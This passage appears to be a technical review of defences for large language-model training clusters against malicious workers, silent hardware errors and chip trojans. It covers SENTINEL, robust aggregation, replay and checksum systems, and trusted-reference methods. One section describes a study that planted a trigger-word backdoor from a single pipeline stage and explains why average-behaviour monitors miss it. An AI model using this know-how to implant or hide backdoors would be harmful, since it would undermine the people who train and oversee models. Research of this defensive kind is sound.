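The main reported result is an F1 score consistently above 90%. On this dataset, the score exceeds 90% for 11 of the 12 attacks on activations but only 5 of the 12 on activation gradients.

Activation gradients with reversed signs escaped detection completely, probably because uncorrupted activation gradients vary so much from text to text that their average is close to zero. A gradient and its sign-reversed copy are then about equally far from the average, and each differs from it in sign in about half of the entries.

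Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that undetected attacks do little harm. The harm is small compared with a loss of 11.76, but raising the loss from 3.82 to 3.99 increases perplexity by about 18%, which would be a serious failure in an expensive training run. Oddly, reversing 1% of the signs did more damage than reversing all of them.

In a harder test, three of the eight workers at each monitored stage were malicious and used a mixture of attacks. SENTINEL's F1 score for detecting them was between 87% and 90% on three datasets. On one dataset, the figures correspond to banning 36 of 39 malicious workers and 7 honest ones. A data centre would probably send a flagged server for testing instead of banning it, so a few false alarms would be tolerable.

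The largest model had 4 billion parameters and was trained by 176 workers simulated on eight GPUs. SENTINEL's F1 score fell to 80% because it missed almost a third of the attackers, although the loss was only about 0.05 higher than without an attack. A separate test of the smaller model used 128 real machines in the cloud and reached F1 scores of 80% and 86%.

The running average is essential. When the verifiers compared messages only with the current step's average, precision fell to 23% and the loss rose to 6.25. This fits the proof by Karimireddy and colleagues that defences without memory have a basic weakness.

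The evidence for SENTINEL is weaker when attackers adapt. In one test, malicious workers kept their own running averages and pushed their messages towards a chosen target, and SENTINEL caught them all. But this attack was not subtle, since it raised the loss to almost 7.8 without a defence. If attackers changed their messages more slowly, the verifier's average might shift with them, as it does with small hidden errors in data parallelism.

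A convergence proof shows that attackers who stay below the threshold can keep training from converging exactly, but that training still settles within a region whose size is proportional to the threshold. This bound can be very loose because it multiplies together the maximum error amplification of each later stage. If each of 12 later stages could amplify an error by a factor of up to 1.5, the product would be about 130. The proof also assumes a fixed threshold and a simpler optimizer than the AdamW used in the experiments.

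### SENTINEL's assumptions in a data centre

SENTINEL needs fewer than half the copies of each stage to be bad. For c copies of each of s stages, Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that random placement keeps an honest majority at every stage, with probability at least 1 − ε, if the number of bad workers is at most

c·s/2 − s · √((c/2) · ln(s/ε))

Llama 3's main layout has 128 copies of 16 stages, or 2,048 servers. If each server counts as one worker, the formula allows 676 of them to be bad at a 1% risk. If bad chips are scattered at random, that corresponds to about 4.9% of all chips, nine times the share that would spoil half the replicas. Checking between stages could therefore tolerate many more bad chips than checking finished gradients, provided the verifiers recognise the corruption.

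The advantage disappears with few copies. With the eight copies of Llama 3's long-sequence phase, the formula gives a negative number, so it provides no guarantee. The experiments also had eight copies, but Dolatabadi and colleagues placed exactly three attackers at each monitored stage. If they had placed the same proportion at random, at least one stage would almost certainly have lost its honest majority.

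If SENTINEL flags more than half of a stage's workers at once, it treats this as a change in training, drops the flags and lets the averages adapt. This is reasonable if most workers are honest. But if a trigger reached most of a stage's chips together, the averages would adapt to their corrupted messages, and SENTINEL would then accept those messages as normal.

The experiments also assume that the machines running the first layer and the last two are honest, because those layers handle the training text and calculate the loss. A group of volunteers can run those layers on machines it owns. In Llama 3's main layout, the first and last stages use 2,048 chips, an eighth of the cluster, and these chips come from the same supplier as the rest. The operator would have to run those stages on different hardware or check them some other way.

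The 1,000-step warm-up, which requires every worker to be honest, is less of a problem. A dormant trojan would not affect it, and a few accidental defects would change the averages and quartiles only slightly.

Finally, the verifiers have to be trustworthy. They can run on ordinary CPUs, and in Pluralis's example each costs about an eighth as much per hour as a GPU worker. In Llama 3's main layout, a middle stage sends at least 4.3 gigabytes of activations forward and the same amount of gradients back at each step, or about 1.4 gigabytes per second. The CPUs already in each server could probably inspect at least a sample of this data. But network cards can copy data directly from one GPU's memory to another's, so the operator would have to make sure the CPU checks the same data the next stage receives.

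Pluralis's public runs show how hard it is to keep verifiers between pipeline stages. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, describes a run of a 7.5-billion-parameter model in which Pluralis checked only the integrity of contributors' code and left verification of the stages for later. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, contributors to a 13-billion-parameter run in September 2026 sent messages directly to each other. In earlier runs, messages had passed through central coordinators, where SENTINEL puts its verifiers.

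SENTINEL may be poorly suited to detecting accidental defects. The attackers in SENTINEL replaced or altered whole messages, whereas most hardware errors are small and would probably fall within the normal range. Running a step twice and comparing exact hashes at the stage boundaries can reveal even a single wrong bit.

### A backdoor from a single stage

All these attacks try to disrupt training, and a large enough disruption shows up in the loss. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) tested a less conspicuous attack, which tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model answer harmful requests whenever they contained a trigger word. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on conversations about finance, with the model split into four stages. The attacker controlled only the second stage and had no access to the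 training text or the model's final output.

The validation loss hardly changed, and the model still learned the finance task. But when harmful requests included the trigger, the share of safe replies fell from 80% to 6%. The backdoor still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests after another round of safety training.

A monitor of average behaviour would probably miss a backdoor. Ordinary training and validation text doesn't contain the trigger, so neither the loss nor a typical message between stages shows how the model responds to it. The tampering might have a side effect that crosses SENTINEL's thresholds, but nobody seems to have tested this, and Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats SENTINEL doesn't address. Their convergence proof doesn't rule out backdoors, because a model can converge normally and still misbehave on a rare input.

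The attacker in this experiment had several advantages over an altered chip. It ran its own software, controlled a quarter of the layers, and knew both the original model and how the system had divided it. There was also only one copy of each stage. In a cluster where every replica updates its own copy of the weights, comparing checksums would quickly expose a stage whose weights differed from the other copies.

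Checksums wouldn't help in Llama 3's layout, where every replica receives the same updated parameters. But each chip updates only about a thousandth of a stage's parameters, so an attacker could match the control in the experiment only by taking over all 1,024 chips that hold the stage. Ersoy and colleagues did not test whether controlling a much smaller part of a stage would be enough.

### Where robust aggregation still applies

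Krum, the trimmed mean and the medians can still combine the parameter gradients from copies of the same stage. The system can apply one of these rules separately to each stage, for example to the 128 gradients for stage 5. A stage 5 server that miscalculates only its own parameter gradients affects only the inputs to the stage 5 rule, but if it sends wrong activations, it may corrupt an input to every stage's rule.

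Robust aggregation rules such as the median don't work on the messages between stages, even across copies of the same stage, because each copy processes different text. A replica processing a recipe needs the activations for that recipe, and a median over 128 unrelated documents would erase them. A verifier can compare these messages to find an unusual one, but it can't reconstruct the correct message from the others.

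Dolatabadi and colleagues combined SENTINEL with Krum and with Bulyan, which gave final losses of 3.87 and 3.88, compared with 3.83 for SENTINEL with plain averaging. This shows that the methods can run together, but it provides little evidence of their combined security because the attackers corrupted only the messages between stages, not the gradient averaging. Also, with three bad workers, Krum needs at least nine copies of a stage and Bulyan needs at least 15, but the experiment had eight.

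## Repeating and checking the computation instead of the gradients

Two healthy chips that do the same arithmetic on the same numbers in the same order return identical bits. The system repeats one chip's calculation, or checks it with a smaller one, and compares the results. With no sampling noise between repeated runs, any difference is an error, even if it is far too small for a robust aggregation rule to detect. Such checks also work inside a replica, where chips that split up a layer or a pipeline have no duplicate results to vote on. The earliest methods at least triple the arithmetic, while those in use on large clusters add a few per cent or less.

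### Several workers, one gradient

In *DRACO*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018) gave several workers the same data and had the server take a majority vote on their gradients. They proved that the server can recover the exact sum despite any f corrupted workers only if, on average, at least 2f + 1 workers compute each gradient. Suppose only 2f workers compute one, and f of them report 3 while the other f report 5. The server can't tell which value is correct, but one more uncorrupted worker would give the correct value a majority.

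Llama 3's main layout has 128 replicas, so f = 1 gives 42 groups of three. The groups process 42 different shares of text at a time instead of 128, so training takes about three times as long. It takes five times as long for f = 2 and 25 times as long for f = 12. But the trained model is identical to one from a run without corruption, which no robust aggregation rule can guarantee.

Chen and colleagues tested DRACO on 45 cloud machines, 5 of them corrupted. For ResNet-152, an image classifier, DRACO increased the time spent computing gradients from 1.6 to 20.8 seconds per step. It was still faster overall than the geometric median, which took the server more than 160 seconds per step. In a frontier cluster, DRACO would probably be slower than the geometric median, because gradients take far longer to compute there and thousands of chips could share the aggregation.

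*DETOX* (Rajput, Charles and colleagues, 2019) uses smaller groups and tolerates a few corrupted votes. Each group votes on its gradient, the server averages the winning gradients in batches, and a robust rule such as the geometric median combines the averages. If 12 of 126 replicas are corrupted and the groups are random, groups of three give 42 votes, of which one is corrupted on average. With 125 replicas in groups of five and the same 12 corrupted, the chance that any of the 25 votes is corrupted is about 15%.

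This works only if the groups are random. An attacker who can choose which workers to corrupt could pick two in each of six groups, and those 12 corrupted replicas would then control 6 of the 42 votes. *ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) is designed for this attacker. It gives each worker several small shares of the data and limits how much the shares overlap within any small set of workers, so corrupted workers seldom form a majority on any share. In the paper's simulations, this reduced the fraction of corrupted gradients by 36% on average compared with the best earlier methods.

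Detecting a disagreement takes fewer copies of a gradient than settling it by vote. *Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding through Local Gradient Computations* (Hofmeister, Maßny and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme that needs only f + 1 copies, because a trusted main node recomputes up to f disputed gradients. With at most f corrupt workers, at least one copy is correct, so if all the copies agree, they are all correct.

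If two workers return different gradients for the same examples, the main node requests each worker's gradient total over the first half of the examples and gets the total for the second half by subtraction. It then repeats this on a half where the totals differ. With 32 text sequences per worker, five rounds narrow the difference to one sequence, and the main node computes that gradient itself to see which worker was wrong. For a frontier model, the main node would have to hold the whole model, so it would in effect be a replica made of chips that the operator already has reason to trust.

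Even this doubles the arithmetic. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two to three times the computation in simulated clusters of up to 600,000 GPUs, but it is designed to survive crashes. It uses whichever copies are still available and doesn't compare them, so it wouldn't catch a chip that keeps running and returns wrong numbers.

### Getting healthy chips to agree

Comparing results bit by bit requires reproducible training, which takes some work because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating point, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because neighbouring numbers of that size are 8 apart, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

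GPU programs often add numbers in the order they become available, and the communication library may change its order when a network link fails. Zheng and colleagues describe how ByteDance removes this variation. Its software fixes the random seeds, uses versions of each operation that always add in the same order, and prevents the communication library from adapting to the network. Training can still shuffle its data if the software can regenerate the same shuffle.

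ByteDance keeps these settings on during normal training so engineers can reproduce any step later. The settings changed the time per step by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%. A replay also has to use the original set-up, including the number of GPUs. Zheng and colleagues found that the loss differed more between healthy runs on 64 and 128 GPUs than between runs on healthy and faulty hardware with 64 GPUs.

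### Replaying suspicious steps

Google's method is the simplest. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a system that monitors the training metrics, immediately repeats any suspicious step, and compares checksums (short summaries of the numbers) from each chip. Google repeated about 0.25% of steps and found real hardware corruption in 6% of those, or about one in 6,700 of all steps. The run used several pods of 8,960 TPUs each, spread over multiple data centres.

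Most of the alarms were false, but each required repeating only one step. The method usually identified a newly faulty chip within a few minutes. On earlier large runs this could take many hours, and Google then had to repeat a large number of possibly corrupted steps. The method's weakness is that it replays a step only when something looks abnormal, and many hardware errors barely change the loss.

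ByteDance needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines in one case that Wan and colleagues describe. Its later system, SDCHunter, repeats the real training work instead. Zheng and colleagues designed it to start when something has visibly gone wrong, such as a loss spike or an unexplained crash:

1. The system reloads a checkpoint and divides the replicas into two halves.
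2. Both halves train on the same data, for fewer than 100 steps.
3. Each replica computes hashes of the messages between its pipeline stages, and the system compares them with the hashes from the other half.
4. If the hashes differ, the system removes the suspect machines and training resumes on the rest.
5. Engineers replay the faulty step offline, compare every intermediate result with that of a healthy group, and trace the first difference to one GPU.

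In Llama 3's main layout, this would give 64 pairs of replicas. Suppose one pair's hashes match through stage 6 of the forward pass and start to differ at stage 7. The fault is then in stage 7 of one of the two replicas, which narrows the search from 16,384 chips to 16. A third replica on spare healthy machines can show which of the two was wrong.

Checking at stage boundaries is a compromise between detail and speed. In one measurement, hashing only the messages between machines added 4.3% to the running time, hashing every layer's output added 37%, and hashing every operation's output added 684%. Heavy monitoring also made two defective GPUs produce errors less often, probably because it changed the timing of their work.

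By the time Zheng and colleagues published, SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs. Training resumed within an hour, and identifying the exact GPU took less than another hour. In tests on 128 and 512 GPUs, the hashing slowed training by 1.1% to 3.9%. SDCHunter detected 91% of artificially injected faults and all of the real defective GPUs in the test. Detecting all the real ones is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test could include only defects that ByteDance had confirmed.

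A short replay can also miss a rare error. If a defect affects one step in 10,000, the chance of seeing it in 100 steps is about 1%. SDCHunter found GPUs that erred in only one replay in a hundred million, but that rate is probably for single operations, which a training step repeats many times.

### Checking a matrix product

Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in training, and a chip can check a product without repeating it. Take

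A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = AB = [19 22; 43 50]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The sum of each row of C must equal A times the row sums of B:

1. The row sums of B are 5 + 6 = 11 and 7 + 8 = 15.
2. A times (11, 15) is 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.
3. The row sums of C are 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 50 = 93, so both agree.

If the chip returns 54 instead of 50, the second row of C adds up to 97 instead of the expected 93, and the second column adds up to 76 instead of 72. The error is therefore in the entry where they meet, which is 4 too large. Two errors in the same row can cancel in the row sum, but the column sums will usually reveal them.

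For two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices, the row check takes one operation for every 8,192 in the multiplication. The chip also has to move the data, so the measured overhead is higher.

Rounding makes the check harder. Training often stores results in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Suppose every entry of A is 11 times larger. The second row of C should then be 473 and 550, which add up to 1,023. Bfloat16 can't store either number exactly, since 473 is halfway between the storable values 472 and 474, and 550 is halfway between 548 and 552. The usual rounding rule gives 472 and 552, which add up to 1,024, so the check is off by 1 even though the chip is healthy.

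Faults are harder to detect in longer rows because rounding errors accumulate. The total of 16,384 independent rounding errors is typically about 128 times as large as one of them, and a fault has to be larger still to stand out. A threshold low enough to catch most faults would constantly raise false alarms.

Lei and colleagues avoid most of this problem in AEGIS, ByteDance's system for checking results during training. GPU matrix units multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in a 32-bit format and round only at the end. AEGIS computes its checksums before that rounding, when the example's row still contains 473 and 550. In a test with injected errors, these checksums caught 98% of errors at a size where 16-bit checksums caught none. The 16-bit checksums reached that rate only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger.

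AEGIS also checks attention's backward pass with a shortcut that compares the total gradient going in with the total coming out. The two must be equal because attention splits each token's incoming gradient among the tokens it attended to, in proportions that add up to 1. A mismatch points to an error in at least one of several operations.

A checksum mismatch only makes a result suspicious. AEGIS saves a small part of the inputs and outputs, such as one row of each, and recomputes that part later, while the GPU is waiting for data from another pipeline stage. It reports a fault only if the two results differ. To limit rechecking, it doubles the threshold after a suspicious result and gradually lowers it if no others follow.

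### Using work that training already repeats

Some repetition adds almost no work because many training programs already do it to save memory. They discard the outputs of layers after the forward pass and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. On a chip that works correctly, the two versions are identical. AEGIS uses XOR, an operation on bits, to combine all the numbers in each version into a short fingerprint, then compares the two. A single flipped bit changes the fingerprint. The system needs to check only the last result in a chain of operations, because an earlier error will normally change that result too.

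AEGIS found 18 incidents, 12 through this comparison and 6 through checksums and related warnings. ByteDance applied checksums to only a sample of the matrix products, so the lower count doesn't mean that checksums are worse at finding faults. With sampling, AEGIS slowed training on about 10,000 GPUs by 0.86%. Checking all types of matrix product without sampling slowed tests on up to 1,024 GPUs by at most 2.6%.

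Lei and colleagues also ran AEGIS ten times on each of eight machines that had already produced errors. It caught all eight, while the vendor's diagnostic tests caught two. No single check within AEGIS caught all eight, so combining several is worthwhile. The one faulty GPU that AEGIS is known to have missed in production made its error outside the layers AEGIS covers.

*SpareTrain* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) runs every operation twice. It uses the recomputed layer outputs as the second run wherever it can, and schedules the remaining repeats for when the GPU would otherwise be idle. The system has to keep the inputs for delayed repeats in memory. When memory runs short, it repeats the quickest operations immediately.

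This slowed training by 3% to 14% in tests on up to 32 GPUs. It was also 12% to 35% faster than immediately repeating everything, so even that simpler method took much less than twice as long as normal training. The GPUs were idle for a large part of each step, which left time for the extra work. The overhead could be higher on a cluster that keeps its chips busier.

Park and colleagues chose full duplication partly because they consider checksums impractical at the precision used for training. The AEGIS results weaken that argument for matrix products, but duplication also covers the many other operations that have no simple checksum.

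### Repeating only the fragile part

TrainSDC, the method of Xia and colleagues, uses its extra computation where errors are hardest to see, so it computes all of attention's queries and keys twice. It compares the two results using two fingerprints, one of which also takes each number's position into account so that two errors are less likely to cancel.

For the other operations in the forward pass, TrainSDC uses a median over replicas, but only of a single number. In selected layers, it measures how much a block changes the typical size of the values passing through it:

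gain = log(typical size after the block) − log(typical size before it)

It then subtracts the median gain of the other replicas. For example, if five replicas have gains of 0.10, 0.11, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 and the sixth has 0.45, the sixth is 0.34 above the others' median. TrainSDC compares this gap with the gaps in recent steps and raises an alarm if it is unusually large. The system then discards the gradients and repeats the step.

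This check uses a median, as coordinate-wise median aggregation does, but avoids most of that method's disadvantages. Each replica sends one number per check instead of billions, and the median never replaces a gradient, so the model can still learn rare tokens.

In the backward pass, TrainSDC limits the damage from errors instead of looking for them. It multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ afterwards, which leaves the result unchanged. In between, a flipped bit is less likely to make the gradients huge because they are larger to begin with. For example, a gradient of 2⁻¹⁵ has the exponent bits 01110000 in bfloat16. Scaling makes it 1, with exponent bits 01111111. Flipping any of the last seven of these bits makes the number smaller, and flipping the first turns it into infinity, which ordinary checks catch.

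Xia and colleagues tested TrainSDC on six GPUs with two models of at most about a billion parameters each. TrainSDC slowed training by 1.65% for one model and 6.76% for the other. The final perplexity stayed within 0.2 of that of a fault-free run, even when they corrupted 100,000 values at a time, enough to make unprotected training diverge.

When only ten values were wrong, TrainSDC detected 43% of the forward-pass faults in one model and 41% in the other. With 100,000 wrong values, it detected 86% and 78%. It caught every error in the queries and keys but missed many in the attention scores computed from them. The final models were still close to normal, so most of the missed errors were probably harmless.

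### Coverage and overhead

| Method | What it repeats or checks | Evidence of coverage | Overhead | Largest reported test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRACO | Every gradient, on 2f + 1 workers | Exact result with up to f bad workers | 2f + 1 times the gradient computation | 45 workers |
| Google's replay | Steps with suspicious metrics | 6% of replays found a fault; missed faults unknown | About 0.25% of steps | Several pods of 8,960 chips |
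| SDCHunter | Recent steps, after an alarm | 91% of injected faults | 1.1–3.9% while hashing | 512 GPUs, plus production use |
| AEGIS | Recomputed results and a sample of matrix products | All 8 known faulty machines | 0.86%; up to 2.6% without sampling | About 10,000 GPUs |
| SpareTrain | Every operation | Complete by design | 3–14% | 32 GPUs |
| TrainSDC | Queries and keys, and one number per block in selected layers | 41–86% of injected forward-pass faults | 1.65–6.76% | 6 GPUs |

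The coverage figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different faults, but the overheads clearly differ. On 16,384 GPUs, an overhead of 0.86% equals the output of about 140 GPUs, while DRACO with f = 1 would use the output of nearly 11,000. For accidental defects, which add roughly one faulty GPU a week to a cluster of that size, AEGIS is the best-supported choice, and SDCHunter or a similar replay can handle failures that AEGIS misses.

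### When the second answer is wrong too

All these methods assume that the second result doesn't contain the same error as the first. How safe that assumption is depends on where the second result comes from.

SpareTrain, TrainSDC's repeated queries and keys, and AEGIS's fingerprints all have the same chip do the work twice. This catches intermittent errors but misses a mistake that the chip makes the same way both times. Lei and colleagues found that none of their faulty GPUs erred every time, but AEGIS reports a fault only when two results differ, so it would rarely find a GPU that always makes the same mistake. Zheng and colleagues compared different machines and did find GPUs that erred in every replay. If such a GPU returns the same wrong bits each time, only a different chip or a different calculation will expose it.

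Reproducible training may make this problem worse. One faulty GPU in the AEGIS study had a defect in a single matrix unit, and the same inputs gave correct results on other circuits in the same part of the chip. If the software always sends the same work to the same unit, both runs use the defective unit.

A checksum is safer in this respect because it is a different calculation. Suppose a chip always computes 4 × 8 as 33. In the 2×2 example, the last entry of C becomes 51 instead of 50, and repeating the multiplication gives 51 again. The checksum uses 3 × 11 and 4 × 15, so it still gives 93, which doesn't match the row sum of 94. But AEGIS then repeats the suspicious part of the multiplication, and if the error recurs exactly, the faulty chip could pass this second test. AEGIS also issues separate warnings, without the second test, when one replica's checksum mismatch is vastly larger than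 the others'.

DRACO and SDCHunter compare results from different chips, so they can detect a single chip that is consistently faulty. Zheng and colleagues assume that at least one replica is healthy. Several replicas can be faulty at once, as long as they don't all produce the same wrong hash. If they do, engineers have to fall back on machines they already know to be good. With one or two accidental defects among thousands of chips, matching errors are very unlikely.

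A deliberately altered chip could defeat a check on its own work by computing the fingerprint from the correct result and then passing on a wrong one. Comparing results from two separate chips makes this much harder, but if both contain the same trojan and receive the same data, they may return the same wrong answer.

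## When every chip from one fab carries the same trojan

Robust aggregation needs an uncorrupted majority, and replay needs a second chip that doesn't make the same mistake. Neither condition is guaranteed if every accelerator left the factory (the fab) with the same trojan. When many components share a fault and show it together, engineers call it a common-cause fault.

Such faults can arise without an attacker. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) cites tests in which Wen and colleagues ran 87,840 models on five makes of accelerator. The output differed from an NVIDIA H200's for 0.2% of the models on AMD's chip, 5.1% on Huawei's and 14.1% on Apple's. Wen's team traced many of the differences to faulty operators (routines for single operations), including 13 on Huawei's platform and one on NVIDIA's. Two chips of the same make running the same faulty routine would normally agree, so finding these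 errors required comparing different makes.

### How many replicas fail in the same step

With a trojan in every chip, any of the 128 replicas in Llama 3's main layout could return a corrupted gradient. The number of Byzantine replicas, f, is therefore nominally 128, and no aggregation rule can tolerate more than 63. But a dormant trojan does no harm, and Krum and the median process each step separately, so whether these rules help at a given step depends on how many replicas misbehave in that step.

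| What the trojan does | Robust aggregation | Replay on identical chips |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupts one replica at a time | Limits large errors | Finds the error if the other chip's trojan is inactive |
| Corrupts all replicas in the same step | Fails, because there is no honest majority | Finds the error only if the trojan is inactive during the replay |
| Responds to particular inputs | Limits large errors while fewer than half the replicas receive those inputs | Misses the error, because the replay repeats the inputs |
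| Adds a small constant bias in every chip | Fails, because all gradients shift together | Misses the error, because both chips have the same bias |

An attacker who corrupts replicas in turn can't shift the output of a robust aggregation rule very far in any one step, but can defeat defences that rely on a worker's history. For example, a system that bans misbehaving workers would eventually ban all of them.

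Robust aggregation can limit the damage from a trojan triggered by input data, but replay on a second chip with the same trojan can't detect it. Each of the 128 replicas processes 16 sequences per step, all different. If a trigger pattern occurs in one sequence out of 10,000, it reaches any replica in only about one step in five, and then usually just one. The pattern would have to occur in about 4% of all sequences to corrupt half the replicas. Replay gives the second chip the same text, so its trojan responds in the same way and the results match.

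This advantage disappears if the trigger is a pattern in the model's weights. Every replica has the same weights, so the trojan would activate in all of them at once and also during a replay, and neither defence would detect it.

A constant bias also defeats both defences. If every replica's value shifts by 0.11σ, where σ is the normal spread between replicas, the average and the median both shift by 0.11σ. The average shifts about ten times as far as it would if only 12 replicas had the bias.

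However, a constant bias should be easy to detect by checking the chip's results against a different computer's. Veit compared 32-bit matrix products from an H100 and an AMD MI300X with more exact results from a CPU. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, the entries were off by about 0.0002 on average. If a healthy chip's errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, the average of all 268 million signed errors should be within about 0.00000002 of zero. A bias of 0.000001 would therefore stand out, even though it is only a two-hundredth of the typical rounding error. The operator needs to run this test only occasionally, because a constant bias is always present.

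### Trojans that researchers have built

Published trojans for AI accelerators are research prototypes, and nearly all of them target inference, the use of a finished model. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) split a backdoor between the model and the chip. They altered the model slightly so that at most three neurons gave unusually high values when an image contained a trigger. A small circuit detected those values and changed the model's answer. The attack succeeded every time on three image datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. The circuit added as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use.

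Scanning the model for backdoors didn't reveal the attack, because the altered model still gave correct answers on an unmodified chip. But the attacker must be able to change the weights, which a fab normally can't do to a model that someone else trains later. Amgain and colleagues also restrict their attack to specialised chips for small devices, excluding data-centre GPUs.

A counter can trigger the trojan instead. In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) put a trojan into a small image classifier on a reprogrammable chip. One version altered every fifth answer, and another altered every answer from the fifth onwards. The second cut accuracy on handwritten digits from 92.96% to 10.12%, about the same as guessing. The design software's test missed the trojan because it checks a single input and resets the design before each check, so the counter never reached five.

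In a training cluster, chips in the same position of each replica perform nearly the same sequence of operations. Trojan counters that started together would therefore reach their limit at about the same step, which is the worst case for robust aggregation. Replaying the step a moment later could reveal a trojan that corrupts only every thousandth operation, because its counter would have advanced, but not one that stays active.

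A fab finishes chips long before anyone trains a model on them, so an attacker there has to guess what the chips will run. The trojan in *Evil from Within* (2023) avoids this problem because an attacker can program it separately from manufacturing. It replaced selected model parameters inside a commercial Xilinx accelerator design, which made a model classify stop signs as right-of-way signs.

*Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) describes an attack that needs no extra circuit. A malicious fab swaps some of the inputs to a chip's adders. The sums stay correct, since the order of addition doesn't matter, but certain transistors wear out faster. In simulations, after four years of use, image classifiers had lost 51% of their accuracy on average, and transformers 14%. The attacker can't choose exactly when errors begin. Small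 manufacturing differences would make some chips fail before others, so a robust aggregation rule might help at first, and the early failures would give the operator some warning.

There is much less evidence about training. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) state that trojans in GPUs or TPUs can corrupt models or insert backdoors, but they don't describe a case of this happening during training.

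The closest experiment is *FooBaR* (Breier, Hou and colleagues, 2021), which used injected faults instead of a trojan. The attackers forced some neurons in a hidden layer to output zero whenever the network was training on images of one chosen class. The trained network classified ordinary digits as well as before, but the attackers could calculate strange-looking images to fool it, and it confidently assigned 60% to 100% of these to the chosen class. The attack worked with as few as 25 affected neurons.

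The attacker in that experiment could see the training data and knew when an image of the chosen class came up. A circuit in a GPU would not have that information, and a frontier model is much larger than these digit classifiers. Nobody seems to have publicly demonstrated a trojan in a data-centre accelerator that corrupts a training run, although ruining a run should be much easier than planting a backdoor.

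### Learning from a corrupted majority

Some methods still work when most workers are corrupted. They all rely on extra information that the attacker can't alter.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, have the server test every gradient on a small batch of its own data. If x is the current list of parameters, γ the learning rate and u a worker's gradient, the score is

score(u) = L(x) − L(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

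Here L is the loss on the server's batch. The first two terms measure how much the loss would fall if the server used this gradient alone, and the last term, weighted by a small constant ρ, penalises very long gradients. The server discards the b gradients with the lowest scores and averages the rest. It draws its batch only after all the gradients have arrived, so the corrupted workers can't tailor their gradients to it.

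Zeno needs only one honest worker, as long as b, the number of gradients it discards at each step, is at least the number of corrupted workers. If the two numbers are equal, the noise term in the proof is the same as for averaging only the honest gradients. Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on a small image classifier with 20 workers. The classifier still trained well when more than half the workers were faulty, even though the server used only four images per step to score the gradients.

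To use Zeno on Llama 3 405B, the server would have to test 128 versions of the model at each step. With one text sequence per version, this would take about 2% as much arithmetic as the training step, or the work of nearly three replicas. Zeno would also miss a backdoor that leaves the loss on ordinary text unchanged.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use a small clean dataset to calculate a reference gradient:

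1. The server computes the cosine of the angle between each worker's gradient and the reference. This is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
2. It uses the cosine as the worker's weight, replacing negative values with zero.
3. It rescales every gradient to the length of the reference and takes the weighted average.

Suppose the reference is (1, 0) and five workers send (0.8, 0.6), (3, 4), (−10, 0), (−6, 8) and (0, 50). Their cosines with the reference are 0.8, 0.6, −1, −0.6 and 0, so the last three workers have no influence, although they are the majority. The result is (0.71, 0.69).

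Cao and colleagues' method, FLTrust, needed fewer than 100 clean examples. When 60% of the workers were corrupted and used an attack designed against FLTrust, a digit classifier trained with it had a 4% error rate, the same as with plain averaging and no attack.

Language-model gradients would make this harder because they are noisy. At the noise levels Aach and colleagues measured, the cosine between two honest Llama 3 replicas' gradients would be only about 0.1 to 0.2. If a corrupted worker sent the true gradient without noise, its cosine with an honest replica's gradient would be 0.3 to 0.5. It could add a harmful component equal in magnitude to the true gradient and still receive more weight than an honest replica.

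Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, studied the general problem of learning when only a fraction α of the data is genuine. If α is at most half, an algorithm can't always tell which data is genuine. For example, the fake half may be a shifted copy of the genuine half. But the algorithm can return a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. For estimating an average, the error of that answer is on the order of σ/√α, where σ bounds the spread of the genuine data in any direction. If a quarter of the replicas were honest, the list might have around four candidates. At least one would be fairly accurate, with about twice the error expected from mostly honest data, but the others could be far off.

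A few verified data points can then identify the right candidate, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Charikar and colleagues call this semi-verified learning. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced only low-accuracy lists, which made the final answer inaccurate too, and looks for more accurate methods.

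The theory fits a training cluster poorly. One of its main technical results assumes at least as many genuine data points as dimensions, but a Llama 3 step has 128 gradients with 405 billion entries each. And if every replica is corrupted, α is zero and the list may not contain a good answer.

### Which chip computes the reference?

All these methods assume that the machine doing the checking is honest. Cao and colleagues state that the attacker doesn't compromise the server, and *Bant* (2025), which also tests updates on the server's own data, calls the server "obviously an honest device". This assumption is reasonable when a company trains a model on its customers' phones. But in a GPU cluster, the server would normally be another group of GPUs from the same fab, so it would carry the same trojan.

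FLTrust weights each gradient by its similarity to a reference gradient computed on clean data. Clean data doesn't solve this problem, because the chip that computes the reference carries the same trojan and its arithmetic can't be trusted. If every chip has the same constant bias, the reference has it too. If a trigger activates every trojan at once, the reference may be as wrong as the gradients compared with it, and FLTrust would then give the corrupted gradients more weight.

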